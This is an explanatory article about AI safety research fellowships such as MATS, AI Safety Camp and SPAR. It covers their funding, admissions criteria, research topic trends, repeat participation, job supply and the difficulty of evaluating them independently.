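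Later grants to the camp's projects are another possible measure of quality. AI Safety Camp counted $1.4 million in such grants by early 2025, and two projects received 65% of it. One of the two, "AGI Inherent Non-Safety", got $305,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, apparently for the line of argument that Kwa considered unsound, so a grant from another funder doesn't settle whether Kwa was right. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $10,000 to a project from the ninth camp, so it was still willing to back individual teams.

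### What MATS changed

MATS doesn't depend on a forum appeal to stay open, so feedback is more likely to affect how it chooses people and topics. After its winter 2024 programme, it planned to set up an advisory board for choosing mentors and to reduce its research's heavy focus on interpretability. A board can help only if MATS has enough good mentors to choose from, and in summer 2023 it turned down only about two.

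MATS has widened its range of topics by adding tracks such as biosecurity. Interpretability is now less dominant among the subjects on offer, though the number of tracks doesn't show how many fellows are in each.

The May 2026 analyses were meant to shape admissions for the autumn cohort. MATS recommended dropping the coding test or giving it less weight, because scores predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them. It said the summer round was already moving that way. Applicants for experimental work in the winter 2027 round could still expect a coding test, though MATS may have replaced the old test with a better one or reduced its weight.

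MATS also recommended that reviewers keep scoring applicants' publication records, which it called the most consistent signal across cohorts. Outsiders can't easily check whether reviewers did so, because applicants can't see how they are scored. If reviewers did, it probably helps MATS find people who will publish. But it also favours people who might have published without MATS, so it could raise the programme's paper count while reducing the difference the programme makes.

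According to the analysis, better selection may not help much. Mentors' ratings stayed about the same when MATS centralised part of its review for the ninth cohort. The analysis made recommendations about whom to admit and used mentors' ratings and publications as outcomes. These measures would barely distinguish a fellow whose paper changed how a company trains its models from one whose paper nobody used.

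### Whether topics follow results or fashion

Garg, who had been applying for AI safety research jobs, collected the public lists of projects and mentor streams at MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and labelled each project and stream by theme. Garg treats every project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn.

A survey like this can show what research mentors are choosing in late 2026, but not why. If forty projects use the same method, it may be because it has worked, because funders like it, or because the mentors learned it as fellows. Telling these explanations apart would require project lists from several years and evidence of what mentors did after a popular method gave disappointing results.

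Interpretability is one such case. The most cited MATS paper is about sparse autoencoders, but researchers at Google DeepMind later published negative results for the method on practical tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains that DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. The team now tries to solve problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, and measures its progress empirically.

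Neel Nanda seems to have moved away from sparse autoencoders because of results. Someone who chose topics by citations would have continued working on them. Nanda also takes on MATS fellows through a separate selection process, so this change could reach newcomers quickly. But one team is weak evidence about a hundred mentors, many of whom don't publish their reasons for changing topic.

Topics at AI Safety Camp depend more on who applies to lead a project. Linsefors described the approach as "lets try everything" and accepted projects with a reasonable plan, a coherent theory of change and no large risk of doing harm. This gives unfashionable ideas a chance, but it also lets a new lead revive a research approach they believe in after it has disappointed other people.

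### From one programme to the next

If fellowships mainly prepared people for other fellowships, they would start to resemble Hurford's Club Club. In *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Christopher Clay looked for this in 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who had done at least one of nine fellowships. The larger ones included MATS, GovAI, Pivotal, the research fellowship ERA, and Talos, which focuses on placing people in jobs.

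| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

Altogether, 139 people (21.5%) had done another fellowship, and 13 of them had done one both before and after. Most people therefore seem to do only one. The true figures are probably higher, because Clay included current fellows, who haven't had time to do another, and people are less likely to list less prestigious programmes. Clay estimated that the profiles covered only a third to a half of all alumni.

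Clay thought it inefficient for one fellow in nine to do another fellowship afterwards. A commenter, who had found that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, compared repeating fellowships to students doing several internships. Some people may need six months of training instead of three. Repeated fellowships would be more worrying if people did them because they couldn't find jobs, but LinkedIn profiles don't show whether that is the reason.

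Some people move between programmes because of how the programmes select applicants. Clay found nine direct moves between AI Safety Camp and MATS, and 13 between SPAR and MATS. During the camp's 2024 appeal, one commenter argued that the field needed an introductory research programme because MATS asked applicants about their research experience. If MATS gives more weight to publications, newcomers have more reason to do an earlier programme in order to publish.

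Alumni can also perpetuate the system by running it. AI Safety Camp's 2025 funding case lists about 57 jobs, internships and founding roles that alumni went on to take. By a rough count, between five and eight were at organisations that mainly train or support newcomers, such as MATS and BlueDot, which runs courses. The same person may appear more than once, and the list doesn't count mentors. Still, it suggests that most alumni whose jobs the camp knew about had gone into research, policy or advocacy. (The organisers included a job at OpenAI, while noting that they considered such jobs harmful on balance.)

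A few programmes produce more programmes. In November 2026, cleverhack listed two from the Generator Residency, one for senior security professionals and one for technical people moving into policy. These could be useful, since *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* argues that nearly all entry programmes are aimed at researchers even though other careers are more neglected. *AI Safety Camp 11* lists a new YouTube channel for short videos among the camp's 2026 projects. A team can deliver a product like that without doing any research.

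### Whether there are enough jobs

Kidd has estimated that applications to MATS multiply by 1.4 to 1.7 each year, while the field grows by about 25%. If both rates held for three years, applications would grow 2.7 to 4.9 times and the field would almost double, leaving 1.4 to 2.5 times as many applications for each position in the field as now. Transformer reported a twentyfold rise in applications over three years, or about 2.7 times a year, so applications per position may rise faster than Kidd's range implies.

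It is better to compare new positions with the number of fellows who finish training than with the number of applicants. If the field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers and grows by 25%, it adds 500 to 1,000 positions a year. Żurek estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would finish research programmes in 2026. That would be two to five fellows for each new position, not counting people who apply without having done a fellowship.

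This exaggerates the shortage somewhat. Jobs also open up when people leave, some fellows return to a degree, and anyone who does two programmes in a year is counted twice. Clay judged that about 80% of alumni were working in AI safety, which suggests that most could find work in the field. But Clay made the estimate quickly, without a formal definition of AI safety work, and people who have left the field may have removed the fellowship from their profiles. Most of those alumni also finished their fellowships before the latest growth in places.

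Clay estimates that a further 4.5%, or about 30 people, worked at frontier laboratories outside the safety teams. If some of them are making AI more capable, their work may be harmful, and a count of alumni in good jobs would not show this.

If jobs don't keep pace with the number of fellows, a fellowship can keep attracting stronger applicants, producing better papers and earning higher ratings while adding fewer and fewer researchers to the field. Its organisers would see little wrong, because tougher competition for places makes each cohort look stronger. To notice and correct the problem, they would have to track what fellows do a year or two after the programme, then admit fewer of them or help create more jobs.

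### Who evaluates the programmes

The people with the best data usually have a stake in the answer. MATS, for example, probably carried out the 2026 analysis of its own admissions. Clay had no programme to defend but could find only 218 MATS profiles, while MATS counted 446 alumni. Coefficient Giving has both money and access, according to Kidd, but hasn't published its investigations.

AI Safety Camp tried to avoid this problem by paying Arb for an outside assessment. In their January 2024 appeal, the organisers quoted Arb's two middle estimates of the cost per new researcher, before Arb had published the full range.

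Commenters on the appeal disagreed about how much the payment mattered. One argued that people very rarely strongly criticise whoever is paying them in public. An organiser answered that this was a one-off job, so Arb had no future fees to protect. The commenter replied that evaluators still feel indebted, and that potential clients are watching. Linsefors said that the organisers had asked for an honest evaluation and hadn't tried to influence it, but accepted that outsiders couldn't know this.

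Some people have proposed a "GiveWell for AI safety", which would compare programmes and publish its reasoning as GiveWell does for charities. There is some demand for one, since a grantmaker commenting on Clay's study admitted finding fellowships puzzling to evaluate. On Manifund, Kidd helped fund an outside impact analysis, having seen very little work of this kind, but warned that it would probably be hard and might need more money.

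Kidd also had conflicts of interest as a co-director of MATS and a regular funder of other AI safety projects. Kidd's future as a grantmaker probably depended on those projects' success. Kidd paid only part of the cost, which left room for other donors, and asked the analyst to put the key results in a public database where others could find discrepancies.

An evaluator of this kind could run blind comparisons of fellows' work and follow up applicants who narrowly missed a place, though it couldn't count prevented deaths as GiveWell does. Arb's study cost $10,000, about a quarter of Kidd's figure for the cost of one extra MATS fellow. A funder could pay for several such studies, choose the evaluators itself and agree in advance to publish whatever they found, so that no programme would be paying its own evaluator.
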